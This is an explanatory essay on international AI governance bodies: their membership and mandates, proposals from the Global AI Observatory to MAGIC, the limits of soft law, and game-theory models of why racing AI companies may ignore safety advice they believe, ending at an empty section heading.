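# International AI bodies: who would sit on them, what they would do, and whether they can persuade companies to build beneficial AI

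## What an international AI body is and what persuasion means

An international AI body is a standing organisation, panel or network through which several countries deal with artificial intelligence together. Scholars and public figures have proposed such bodies since the late 2010s, and *International AI Institutions* reviews forty-nine of these proposals. Many are modelled on older institutions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) lists the popular models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; CERN, the European physics laboratory; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, was principal researcher for the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He writes that governments discussing the matter at a UN summit in 2024 had neither the desire nor the money for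 an ambitious institution.

The bodies that governments have set up are modest, and none can compel a company. They can affect what companies build only by persuading the companies or by persuading a government that can compel them.

### Four kinds of body

The most formal kind is the intergovernmental organisation, which states found by treaty. The treaty sets its membership and its mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. The World Health Organization is one, and the example in AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, reported that 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. States can give such an organisation inspectors and sanctions, or only a secretariat and an annual meeting. WAICO's stated purpose is to promote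 cooperation.

The members of an expert panel are individuals rather than states. They serve in a personal capacity, so a Brazilian member takes no instructions from her government. The UN General Assembly, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a 40-member scientific panel of this kind to write "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summaries of research. Independence makes such findings easier to believe, but it also means that no government has promised to act on them.

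Some governments have offices whose technical staff test advanced AI models. A network links these offices, though each keeps its own budget and answers to its own government. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the main example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which AISI belongs. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: nine countries and the European Union. Its first joint guidance document covers topics such as choosing a benchmark, reporting test settings, and drawing out what a model can really do. The document makes recommendations to outside evaluators and contains no rules for companies.

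An industry association has companies as members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. Member firms fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. Membership depends on whether a firm has a "frontier" model, which the Forum defines as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Strictly speaking, the Forum is not an international AI body, since no country belongs to it. But it has direct contact with the people who build the models, which the other kinds of body mostly lack.

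Governments also meet in groups such as the G7 and the G20, which have no founding treaty. *International AI Institutions* classes them as informal intergovernmental organisations and notes that they can often act faster because their members already agree on much.

### How a body reaches a company

Most of the leading models come from a few firms in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (such as DeepSeek). Chesterman argues that the central difficulty for global governance is that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, while international law remains largely an arrangement among states. He points to the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, in which UN members committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

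UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took the same approach in its 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains, the Recommendation offers ethical guidance to everyone involved in AI but is addressed to governments. UNESCO asked its member states to apply it voluntarily, through legislation or other means, and to engage with companies.

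UNESCO can only persuade governments. If a government then passes a law, a company that obeys it has been compelled rather than persuaded. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that states keep the decisive role in negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments on AI, even in forums where companies take part. So when a company changes course after an international body takes a position, government action is often a more likely explanation than persuasion by the body itself.

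A body can also address companies directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes one example, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which provides for public reporting through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

A body can also work through an intermediary other than a government. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, call it orchestration when an organisation enlists a willing intermediary and supports it with resources and ideas to pursue a shared goal. They contrast this with delegation, in which the organisation has hard, contract-like control over its agent. The testing network's guidance looks like orchestration, because the national offices advise independent evaluators, who test companies' models. Everyone takes part voluntarily, so the attempt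 fails if the evaluators ignore the advice or a company refuses them access.

### Soft law

Most of what these bodies produce is soft law, meaning principles, codes and recommendations that states or companies accept but no court enforces. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also counts technical standards and certification programmes as soft law, and notes that soft law on AI has grown faster than hard law and now outnumbers it. National governments rely on soft law too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 instruments and found that only six were regulations or similar rules made under a statute. The instruments contained 94 requirements worded with "must", most of which were not in hard law.

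*International AI Institutions* records the objection that a non-binding agreement may create the appearance of a common position without "much teeth", but also notes that informal norms can be influential and gain adherents. Chesterman cites human rights as an encouraging precedent because states deliberately began with broad membership and weak obligations. That process took much of the twentieth century, and Chesterman doubts that AI allows so much time.

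### From persuasion to compulsion

Persuasion means changing what a company does through evidence, argument, norms or reputation, without legal force or payment. Some of these methods put more pressure on a company than others.

Evidence puts the least pressure on a company. Suppose a panel reports that a certain kind of model substantially helps people write malicious software. A company that didn't know this, or wasn't sure, may tighten its safeguards without being asked. The panel puts more pressure on companies if it also argues that, given this finding, they should test models for this ability before release. A company can reply that it interprets the finding differently, and the matter may end there.

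Professional norms influence a company's staff. If testing offices in ten jurisdictions agree on how to run an evaluation, an engineer who runs it differently has to justify that to her peers. Goodman and Jinks (2005) argue in *International Law and State Socialization* that states are never persuaded, only the individuals inside them. The same applies to companies, so an international body may convince a safety team without convincing the chief executive.

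In a public comparison, several companies publish answers to the same questions, as the G7 arrangement intends, so customers and journalists can see which of them does least. The strongest form of persuasion is reputational pressure, where a company acts because refusing would embarrass it, whatever it thinks of the request.

Some scholars would not call those last two means persuasion. In *How to Influence States*, Goodman and Jinks (2004) distinguish three ways of influencing a state: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. In acculturation, a state conforms to what the surrounding group does without weighing the merits much. Their 2005 article illustrates this with Britain and the Genocide Convention, drawing on an archival history by Brian Simpson. British officials condemned genocide throughout but at first thought a treaty unnecessary, because genocide was already a crime under international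 law. No other state was so dismissive, and a Home Office minute of June 1948 called the British position "dangerously near unsupportable". That December, the attorney general warned the foreign secretary that Britain would be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa unless it voted for the Convention, and Britain did.

The Home Office objected to ratification, chiefly over Britain's extradition agreements, and officials were still exchanging minutes on the question in 1960. Embarrassment had been enough to secure a vote within months, but not ratification, which required Britain to change its legal arrangements. Goodman and Jinks warn against generalising from one powerful and law-abiding state, but the pattern is still a reason for caution about companies' voluntary commitments. These are public promises to governments with no legal penalty for breaking them, and a company may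 sign one because its rivals have.

A request stops being persuasion when an authority attaches a material consequence to the response. The mildest form is a conditional benefit. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, for example, shape domestic policy by setting conditions on loans. Restricting market access is stronger. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues under which an international organisation would certify countries' oversight of AI, and countries without a certificate would face trade barriers. Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, is stronger still, and the strongest form is law that forbids or requires something outright. Even legal pressure depends on who governs. Chesterman recalls that the Biden administration adopted export controls in January 2025 on the weights (the learned numbers that make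 a model work) of certain advanced models, and that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

The line between persuasion and compulsion is blurred in places. A company with a damaged reputation may lose customers and money, but this still counts as persuasion because no authority imposed the loss as a penalty. Requests from powerful governments are harder to classify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats a "should" as enforceable soft law if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and as unenforceable if it does not. The same sentence therefore carries more weight from a regulator than from UNESCO. According to Chesterman, the Trump administration provided in 2026 for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. A company that agrees may be convinced by the case for scrutiny,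 but it may also be influenced by the government's control over exports of advanced chips.

### What counts as beneficial

Beneficial AI is AI that is safe and serves society. Almost everyone is in favour of it. WAICO's founders want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and the Frontier Model Forum wants systems that are "safe, secure, and beneficial", but these similar goals can lead to opposite decisions.

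One disagreement is over whether to prioritize wider access or tighter safeguards. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for fair and affordable access to AI models and computing power for all countries, the Tehran Times reported in *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran has its own reasons to complain about technology restrictions, but many poorer countries also worry about being left out. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on severe threats to public safety, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Someone who puts those threats first will want to limit who can use the most capable models, and for what. Letting anyone download a model widens access, but the developer cannot recall the copies if it proves dangerous. The UN General Assembly put both safe, secure systems and open models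 on the agenda of its annual dialogue on AI governance, without ranking them.

People also disagree about whether to focus first on present harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, or on catastrophic risks, such as AI that escapes human control. Chesterman thinks that existing human rights norms and product liability laws can deal with bias and ordinary safety, but that the world lacks red lines against uncontrollable systems. His argument depends on those existing laws working. If a biased system refuses someone a loan and they have no practical way to challenge it, a new institution devoted to hypothetical disasters will look to them like neglect. Governments have also shifted their focus. Their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about safety. The 2025 summit had the theme "AI Action", and many who attended found it closer to a trade show. The later summit in India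 stressed impact and the distribution of benefits.

A company can exploit this disagreement by choosing the definition it already meets. A firm that gives its model away and a firm that keeps it behind strict controls can both say they are building beneficial AI. An observer can therefore judge whether a body has persuaded a company only by looking at a particular request the body made.

### Four questions to ask of any body

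Who are the body's members, and what is its mandate? What can it see inside companies? What happens when a company or government ignores it?

Membership affects what a body knows and whom it is willing to criticise. The Frontier Model Forum can draw on its members' technical staff, but it depends on their fees, so it is unlikely to criticise one of them harshly in public. The UN, by contrast, requires candidates for its AI panel to disclose conflicts of interest. A body's mandate also limits what its members may examine. The General Assembly limited its panel and dialogue to non-military AI, so neither can examine the AI that companies sell to armies.

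Most bodies are weakest at seeing inside companies. *International AI Institutions* reports an argument by Bak-Coleman and colleagues that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while researchers who study digital technology repeatedly face restrictions on access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose a panel with enough leverage to persuade companies to share key data. This is slightly circular, because the panel needs evidence in order to persuade but must first persuade companies to provide it. Evaluators who do get access can't publish everything they find. Canada's testing institute, in a post that AISI summarises, argues for the greatest possible transparency about evaluations but would still withhold sensitive test data on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how to break a model's safeguards.

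If a panel that may only summarise research is ignored, all it can do is publish another report the next year. UNESCO is in much the same position when a government ignores its Recommendation. Under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, a country that stayed outside would face trade barriers, which would give its companies a reason to lobby their government to join.

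## Proposals for an expert agency: who would sit on it and what it would do

The proposals for an international AI agency differ most in how much power they would give it. Some would only have experts publish what they know, while the most ambitious would confine advanced AI development to a single facility.

### Agencies that advise

In one of the earlier proposals, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, the lawyer Erdélyi and the computer scientist Goldsmith (2020) called for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would bring together people from governments, industry and universities. It would be based in a neutral country and write recommendations, guidelines and standards for national policymakers. They wanted it to start before countries adopted policies they could not drop without political damage.

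Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought that a stronger body, with binding commitments and a central authority to enforce them, would eventually suit AI better, because states will be tempted to break the rules and violations will be hard to detect. But they doubted that states would soon hand over decisions that affect national security, and nobody yet knew exactly what needed regulating. So the organisation would start informally and perhaps become more formal later, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gradually became the World Trade Organization.

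By May 2020 other bodies had started working on AI, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith decided that adding another would be counterproductive if an existing one could do the job. Their candidates were the OECD's AI policy observatory, UNESCO, a round table in Dubai, and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had started. None has become the single lead agency they wanted. In October 2026, Chesterman still called the international response fragmented.

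*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes a body that would collect facts and leave decisions to governments. Governments, scientific bodies and universities would be members and would nominate the contributors. The observatory would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, judged by how many people they affect, for how many hours and with what stakes. It would also gather figures on spending and use, run working groups on subjects such as labour markets and health care, offer governments model laws, and publish an annual report looking two or three years ahead. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by the same six people, keeps four of these tasks. It drops the model laws and the suggestion that the observatory set rules for outside access to companies' models.

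Nobody has founded the observatory, but other organisations do parts of its work. The OECD, for example, runs an AI Incidents Monitor.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the four, the Commission on Frontier AI, resembles the observatory. Scientists would dominate its working groups, and its main decision-making bodies would represent many regions. Since there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to summarise, the Commission would also hold conferences and publish research agendas to attract more scientists to the subject. The UN's scientific panel is the closest existing body.

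### Agencies that set standards

The Advanced AI Governance Organization, also proposed by Ho and colleagues, would set international safety standards and help countries put them into practice. Its members would be governments, possibly joined by companies and civil society groups. It might also check compliance. In the mildest version, members would report on their own compliance. A stricter version would examine whether each country had adopted and enforced good rules, and the strictest would send inspectors to large data centres.

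To attract members, Ho and colleagues suggest reserving access to advanced AI or computing power for countries that take part. Members could also refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, as Trager and colleagues propose. Ho and colleagues are less sure that the agency could keep up with AI development, because standards bodies work slowly and a model at the frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available.

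Ho and colleagues list several earlier calls for such a body. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel argued in *The Economist* in April 2023 that the world needs an international agency for AI. The list also includes an OpenAI post on the governance of superintelligence by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and two colleagues. No such agency exists. The network of testing institutes has no inspectors and issues no certificates.

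### Agencies that build or share AI

The third institution in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* is a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI for countries that companies serve badly. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. Member states and development programmes would pool the money, and AI companies would supply much of the technology. But a general-purpose model that helps a clinic may also help someone design a weapon, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some states that wanted to join. Ho and colleagues also doubt that the Collaborative would be the best use of development money, since many societies lack the training and infrastructure to benefit from access alone. No such body exists, although the Iranian request at WAICO's first summit suggests there is demand for one.

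Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would hire leading researchers and engineers to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. It would need a lot of computing power and agreements with companies for access to their models. Governments that worry about AI risk, such as those of the United States and Britain when the paper appeared, would probably start it together with AI companies and civil society groups. Companies might refuse access because a researcher could copy a model or learn how to replicate it. The Project could also do harm by drawing safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the models, so Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places. National testing institutes now do some of the work proposed for the Project.

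*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further. Some developers define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed an international treaty that would make the consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would require cloud-computing providers to block all other training runs above a certain size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Member states would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

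The consortium would choose AI experts for their skill, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to include a range of nationalities where it could. Staff would work in separate groups, on computers with no connection to the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would begin with models about as capable as the largest of 2023 and try to make them provably safe before building more capable ones. Member states would fund the work and share its benefits, starting with scientific discoveries.

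Governments have not adopted the moratorium, and Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left its political feasibility aside. The moratorium would also get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford to train one in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold, which would mean policing more and more computers.

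### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), published shortly before the Paris summit, proposed making the AI summits more permanent. A first track would cover the governance of advanced AI, and countries would qualify by criteria such as technical capability or being home to leading developers. The paper suggested fifteen countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Union. Leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if only countries could be members. A second track, on uses of AI in the public interest, would admit more countries. A small permanent team would support each host country. Velasco and colleagues wanted advanced AI to remain the priority, but the summits in Paris and India moved towards broader themes.

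Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). It suggests a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and some authority to oversee how countries carry out its standards. International conventions could gradually turn those standards into obligations for states. Companies would have to disclose information about their systems and accept safety audits. In an emergency, several countries together could suspend experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. Apart from MAGIC, no other proposal here gives governments such direct control over a company's work, and the General Assembly has not agreed to anything close to it.

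On 2 July 2026 Altman called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" to govern advanced AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, describe this framework as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They think it is better than leaving each country to improvise, but object that Altman did not mention the UN, whose first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was about to open in Geneva.

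Four days later Chesterman and Hall proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and give members a trusted place to share information about serious risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" could start it without waiting for a universal treaty. Chesterman and Hall say Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could build momentum for it. The United States and China would be indispensable later but could not block its creation.

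Few of these proposals explain who would pay, which is a serious omission given how little money governments had for such an institution in 2024. Neither Chesterman and Hall nor Mulgan and colleagues name a funder. The World Internet Conference report suggests development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, mainly to help poorer countries use AI.

### What five disciplines would do

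An expert agency might have a month to advise a company on whether to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The agency would employ AI researchers, economists, sociologists, game theorists and political scientists.

The AI researchers would test the model. They might ask it to break into practice systems, first with the company's safeguards on and then with them off, and compare its results with those of models already on sale. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers can develop many such tests through the remote connection that customers use. Studying the model's internal workings requires its weights, which companies guard closely.

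Economists would estimate who gains and who loses from a release. The company earns the revenue from an early release, but a hospital bears much of the loss if an attacker uses the model to break into its records, so release will look better to the company than it is for society as a whole. The economists would also forecast the effect on jobs. A model that finds flaws cheaply may replace junior security analysts, or it may create work for the people who repair what it finds.

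A company can accept the agency's advice and then change nothing. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warn about rules that remain "merely formal or symbolic", and sociologists could find out whether the agency's advice is likely to remain so too. If the agency recommends a second round of tests, a sociologist who has interviewed the laboratory's staff may know whether the safety team can delay a launch. If it can't, the agency should address its advice to someone who can.

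Game theorists would work out how rivals will respond. Suppose that waiting a month for extra tests would save a company $40 million in expected damage, but would cost it $100 million in sales if its rival launched first and nothing if the rival waited too. The company gains from waiting only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to wait, because that brings the expected loss of sales below $40 million. An agency could try to raise this estimate by giving both companies the same advice on the same day and publishing their replies.

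The political scientists would judge which governments would back the advice. Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite research into how international rules spread, and say that countries accept rules more readily when the rules fit their existing institutions and planned reforms. They also say that influential groups often block a rule at home if they had no part in negotiating it. A political scientist might therefore warn that one country has no office that could supervise the extra tests, and that another country's software industry will fight the tests because nobody consulted it.

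These findings may conflict. The tests may reveal a serious danger, while the game theorists expect a rival to release a similar model within weeks whatever the agency says. The agency could then recommend giving the model first to people who defend software, so they can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. That would favour some people over others, and tests cannot settle whether it is fair. Chesterman and Hall similarly write that scientists and engineers must supply the evidence but cannot by themselves resolve distributional and political questions.

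Most proposals are vague about such staffing. Mulgan and colleagues come closest to a mixed team, since they ask for "disciplinary diversity" and their working group on labour markets would need economists. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want "interdisciplinary expertise" but define members by sector (government, industry or university). Ho and colleagues want their Commission to select AI experts working at the cutting edge, and their Safety Project would add people from "other relevant fields". MAGIC's selection criteria mention only AI expertise. The World Internet Conference report calls for research institutions to assess social and ethical effects as well as technical safety, which implies social scientists without naming them. None of the proposals mentions game theorists in describing its staff, although several raise concerns about races between companies or states.

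People hired from five disciplines might not work well together. Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe businesses that lose patience with slow governments and universities, and academics who watch others struggle with problems that research has already solved. They also report that enthusiasm had already declined in some AI policy groups because so little of the work led to action.

### Who gets a seat

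An agency that didn't involve AI companies might have little to test, because they know their models best and control access to them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want industry involved from the start because regulators lack the expertise and resources to manage alone. The World Internet Conference report warns that large technology companies may then gain too much influence over policy and weaken the rules. If companies were voting members, they could also vote to delay a rival's model.

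Company staff already help design these institutions. Google DeepMind employees co-wrote both *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Their involvement doesn't show that the proposals favour companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* discusses inspections of data centres, which few companies would welcome.

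Giving companies observer status seems the most sensible compromise for an agency that advises on releases. They could explain their models and challenge mistakes in the tests, but they would not vote on the advice. They could still withhold bad news, though. Mulgan and colleagues would reward employees for reporting harmful or illegal conduct, which might reveal some of this news without the employer's consent.

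The choice between a few states and all of them is harder. A small group can agree quickly, and Ho and colleagues think urgent risks may require starting with one. But they warn that a club of like-minded countries may find it harder to enlist others later. Velasco and colleagues' list for the first track contains no African or Latin American country, so most of the world would have no say in agreements about the most powerful systems. Many states are already left out of international AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while about a hundred states were party to none.

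Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already discuss broader AI issues in global institutions, and that the summits should not duplicate those discussions. But a dangerous model affects countries that had no part in building it. A government that only hears about an agreement afterwards has less reason to enforce it, and companies could move work there.

Greater independence can also weaken an agency's political backing. Ho and colleagues want the experts clearly separated from policymakers. They mention the compromise used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists and government representatives approve key documents line by line, but doubt that it would work as well for AI. AI risk researchers lack the mature science that helps climate researchers resist political pressure when governments nominate the experts. Ho and colleagues therefore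 suggest that less formal scientific panels may cope better with fast technical change. Such a panel could publish awkward findings quickly, but governments could also ignore them more easily because they never agreed to the text.

### Two objections

The Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, objects that an international agency would politicise AI and empower experts. The worry about politics is reasonable. Mulgan and colleagues note that China had proposed banning language models with content that "subverts state power", while they expected the United States to want as much freedom as possible. An agency with both countries as members could hardly write one standard for what a chatbot may say about a government. Ho and colleagues would limit their Governance Organization mainly to advanced systems that pose significant global risks. That should help, because the two countries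 have more reason to agree about a model that helps people make pathogens than about political speech, though they could still disagree over who gets to inspect it.

How much power the experts would gain depends on the design. Governments could ignore an alarming report from the observatory, but if access to export markets depended on a certificate, a few technical staff could cost a company billions. MAGIC's scientists would hold a monopoly on a technology that its designers consider dangerous. A defender of an agency can reply that experts already make such decisions inside companies, where outsiders cannot question them, and that a public body can at least publish its reasons and disclose its members' interests. This is a good argument for an advisory agency but a weak one for MAGIC, which would do much of its work in secret.

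Chesterman raises another objection in his review of Matthijs Maas's 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. In its more than 600 pages, he finds more than 400 uses of "we", often in claims about what "we" should do, but no mention of an architect. He argues that showing humanity needs an institution does not explain why the states and companies with the power to create it would do so. He also thinks that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, as when the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. He allows that states sometimes act quickly without a war, as they did to protect the ozone layer, but he sees no consensus on AI and little willingness to coordinate.

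This is a strong objection to MAGIC, which would require the most powerful AI companies to stop their main work. It is weaker against Erdélyi and Goldsmith, who began with an informal body because they did not expect states to give up control, or against Ho and colleagues, who look for incentives that would bring states in. But those incentives depend on power too, because only countries that control advanced chips or large markets can offer access to them as a reward.

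Chesterman himself, with Hall, had called for an agency three months before the review appeared. They argued that building institutions only after a disaster would already be a failure, and proposed addressing the problem of power by starting with states that have something to gain. The plan's weakness is that most frontier companies are in the United States and China, outside the founding coalition. But the coalition would include large markets such as India, Japan and Germany. If their governments jointly required models to go through the agency's tests before sale, companies would have a commercial reason to agree, though this would be pressure through market access rather than persuasion.

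## Why racing companies may not follow advice they believe

A company can believe a warning and still ignore it, because it would lose its market to a rival if it slowed down alone. In a race, each company gains by moving faster than its rivals, even if all of them would be better off going slower. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, has two standard models of such a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, going fast is better for a company whatever its rival does. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a company prefers to be careful as long as it expects its rival to be careful too. An international body that can only persuade is much more likely to succeed in an assurance game.

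### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two companies, A and B, are building similar AI models, and each must choose between careful and fast development. If they make the same choice, they split the market and earn 5 each. If only one goes fast, it earns 9 and its careful rival earns 1. Each fast company also adds a 10% chance of an accident that costs both companies an amount L.

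Suppose both companies believe that L is 10. Having one fast company then costs each of them 1 on average, and having two costs each of them 2. The table lists A's expected earnings first and B's second.

| L = 10 | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A fast** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and only 5 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 3 by going fast and nothing by being careful. So A goes fast either way. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 3 each when they could have had 5 each by both being careful.

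Now a scientific panel reports that an accident would be three times as costly, and both companies believe it.

| L = 30 | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A fast** | 6, −2 | −1, −1 |

Both companies now expect to lose money, but each is still 1 better off going fast than being careful, whatever the other does. They therefore still go fast, even though the panel has changed their minds. Going fast brings a company 4 in extra sales and adds a tenth of L to its expected accident losses, so it remains the better choice until L reaches 40. The company ignores the equal risk it imposes on its rival and any harm to the public.

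The report still cut the advantage of going fast from 3 to 1, so a much smaller penalty or reward would now be enough to change the decision.

Suppose some large buyers, such as hospitals and banks, refuse to buy from a company that skips safety tests. If only one company goes fast, it now earns 7 from the market instead of 9, and everything else stays the same.

| L = 30, with demanding buyers | B careful | B fast |
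|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful, but still does better by going fast if B goes fast. "All careful" and "all fast" are therefore both stable (equilibria, in game theory), because neither company gains by changing its choice alone. This is an assurance game, and the companies could stay stuck at −1 each out of mutual suspicion. A body could help by checking both companies and assuring each that the other is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma that assurance would not help, since a company that knew its rival was careful would still go fast.

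The buyers would not have changed the outcome without the panel. If the companies still thought L was 10, a lone fast company would expect 6, which is more than 5, and both would go fast as before. The outcome also depends on where the buyers take their money. If they gave it to the careful rival, raising its market from 1 to 3, being careful would be the better choice at L = 30 whatever the other company did, so neither company would need assurance about the other.

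Some executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He replied, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An executive can say this without committing to anything, so it is weak evidence of what either company would do.

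### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when a company should cooperate, meaning develop responsibly. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. If a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is what the company earns if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone goes fast, and d if both go fast. With the demanding buyers, a, b, c and d are 5, −2, 4 and −1, and the condition simplifies to p > 1/2. Without those buyers, c is 6, and no value of p satisfies the condition.

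Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this formula. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from mutual cooperation (a), lose less by cooperating alone (b), gain less by exploiting a careful rival (c), or suffer more when everyone goes fast (d). The demanding buyers lowered c. The panel's report lowered c and d, which made cooperation more likely, but it partly offset this by also lowering b from 0 to −2, because a careful company still suffers if its rival causes an accident.

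Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because few customers can judge whether a model is safe. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI companies could work together on shared research problems and open more of their development to oversight. They distinguish this from an agreement to stop competing, which antitrust law might forbid. They also admit that being first may matter less than their analysis assumes, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes.

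The tables treat the choice as a single decision, but companies choose again with every new model. Suppose A and B play the original prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. At L = 10, a company that goes fast first gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it will stay careful only if the chance of another round is at least 60%. At L = 30, it gains 1 once and loses 6 in every later round, so a one-in-seven chance of another round is enough to keep it careful. The panel's report could therefore change what the companies do, if each can see what the other is doing.

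*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a similar result with a much richer model. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When this risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing (keeping level with safety research) are equilibria, as in the assurance game. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

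Firms do better by pacing together than by racing together only if racing carries quite a high risk of disaster. If they start level with safety research, the yearly risk must exceed (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed and α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and safety research moves at half of full speed, the threshold is 10% a year. A panel would need strong evidence to convince a company that its industry had a one-in-ten chance of ending each year. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

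*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing Safe or one and a half steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

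Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. This fits the example, in which a company may respond more to its rival than to a larger estimate of the danger. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone bases policy on them.

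### When knowing more raises the danger

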